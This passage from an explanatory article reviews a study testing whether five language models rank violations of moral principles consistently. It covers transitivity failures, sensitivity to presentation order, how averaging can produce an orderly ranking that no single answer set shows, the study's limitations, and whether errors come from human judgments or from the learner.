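| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
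| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

The 36 sets that fit a single ranking are far more than random choices would produce, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices fit one. Many of the other sets came close. GPT-5.2, for example, failed in only one group of stories, where it chose one principle over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

The effect of presentation order is more damaging. A model's judgment of two acts should not depend on which is presented first, yet in 26 of the 30 comparisons the ranking or the pattern of failure changed with the order. Some changes were trivial. In its least severe group, GPT-5.2 only swapped the bottom two principles. But in one of Grok's groups, the violation of physical care went from the worst of the seven to the second least bad, and most of the ranking changed too.

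A habit of always choosing the first story, or always the second, could produce such a reversal. If the researchers happened to list the pairs in a suitable order, the same habit could also produce a perfectly transitive ranking with no moral content, so transitivity doesn't prove moral competence.

### An order that appears only in the average

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. Four of the five models now fit both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four ranked violations of physical care first and disloyalty last, as most people did in Regenwetter's study. The averages alone could make the models appear to share stable, fairly human moral priorities.

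An average can be orderly when none of the answers behind it are. In this invented example, each percentage is the probability that a model chooses the first wrong as worse:

| Comparison | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty against cheating | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cheating against disloyalty | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cruelty against disloyalty | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In Set 1, cruelty is worse than cheating, cheating is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty is worse than cruelty. Set 2 reverses all three comparisons. The averages still rank cruelty first, cheating second and disloyalty last.

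Gemini is the clearest real case, since none of its 12 sets fit a mixture of rankings but its average did. The average rankings of DeepSeek and Grok also match none of their individual sets. The paper states the same of GPT-5.2, but its detailed results show that GPT-5.2 gave exactly its average ranking in both presentations of the fourth group of stories, so that model's ranking, at least, is not purely a product of averaging.

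Averaging over the two presentation orders can also be a sensible correction. If a model has a weak tendency to treat cruelty as worse and a strong bias toward the first story, averaging may cancel the bias and reveal the tendency. As in the hospital survey, this works only if the two orders shift the answers equally in opposite directions. The average alone doesn't show whether it has removed an error or produced a ranking the model didn't have.

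The researchers tested the models only with reasoning turned off, because they could not extract the probabilities after a model had deliberated. Models sometimes reach different conclusions when they reason before answering, and most serious uses would allow them to reason. The researchers also had to leave out models whose developers do not reveal these probabilities, such as Claude, and the five they tested are no longer the most capable.

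They also relied on human ratings to decide which principle each story violated and how severe the violation was. Severity ratings differed within a group, with people rating the trapping of cats 3.6 out of 5 and the ambassador's jokes 2.8. The models may therefore have ranked disloyalty last because the stories about it were milder, not because the models give loyalty little weight. This doesn't affect the tests of transitivity, which measure only whether the seven stories in a group can be ranked at all.

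### The judgments or the learner

A trained model's mistakes can come from the judgments it learned from or from the way it learned. Delphi approved of genocide when the prompt added that it would make everybody happy. People do not, so the mistake clearly came from the way Delphi learned. The disagreement in the Moral Dilemma Dataset is among people, and Russo and colleagues could observe it without testing any model. The models add a tendency to favour one side, which developers may have encouraged by rewarding the answer that raters like best.

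Circular choices by Llama 4 likewise do not show that human values are circular, and tests on people have found no evidence that they are. But Wasson and colleagues' warning about averages applies to those tests too, because Regenwetter's group combined people's answers to different stories, which could have produced some of the order they found.

If a model trained on human moral judgments predicts most people's verdicts on new cases, those judgments must contain regularities that a general-purpose learner can find. This is evidence against the view that moral judgment follows no pattern, but it does not show that people use the principles in Mikhail's model, that the regularities are innate, or that the verdicts are correct.

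Researchers could separate the two sources of error by training the same model on invented judges whose principles they know. One judge might apply Mikhail's rules without error, and another might always rank the seven principles in the same order. If the model gave circular or order-dependent answers after learning from such a judge, the error would come from the learner. If it copied the invented judges perfectly but predicted real people poorly, the cause would more likely be noise, disagreement or complexity in human judgments. The researchers could then measure the noise by asking the same people again.
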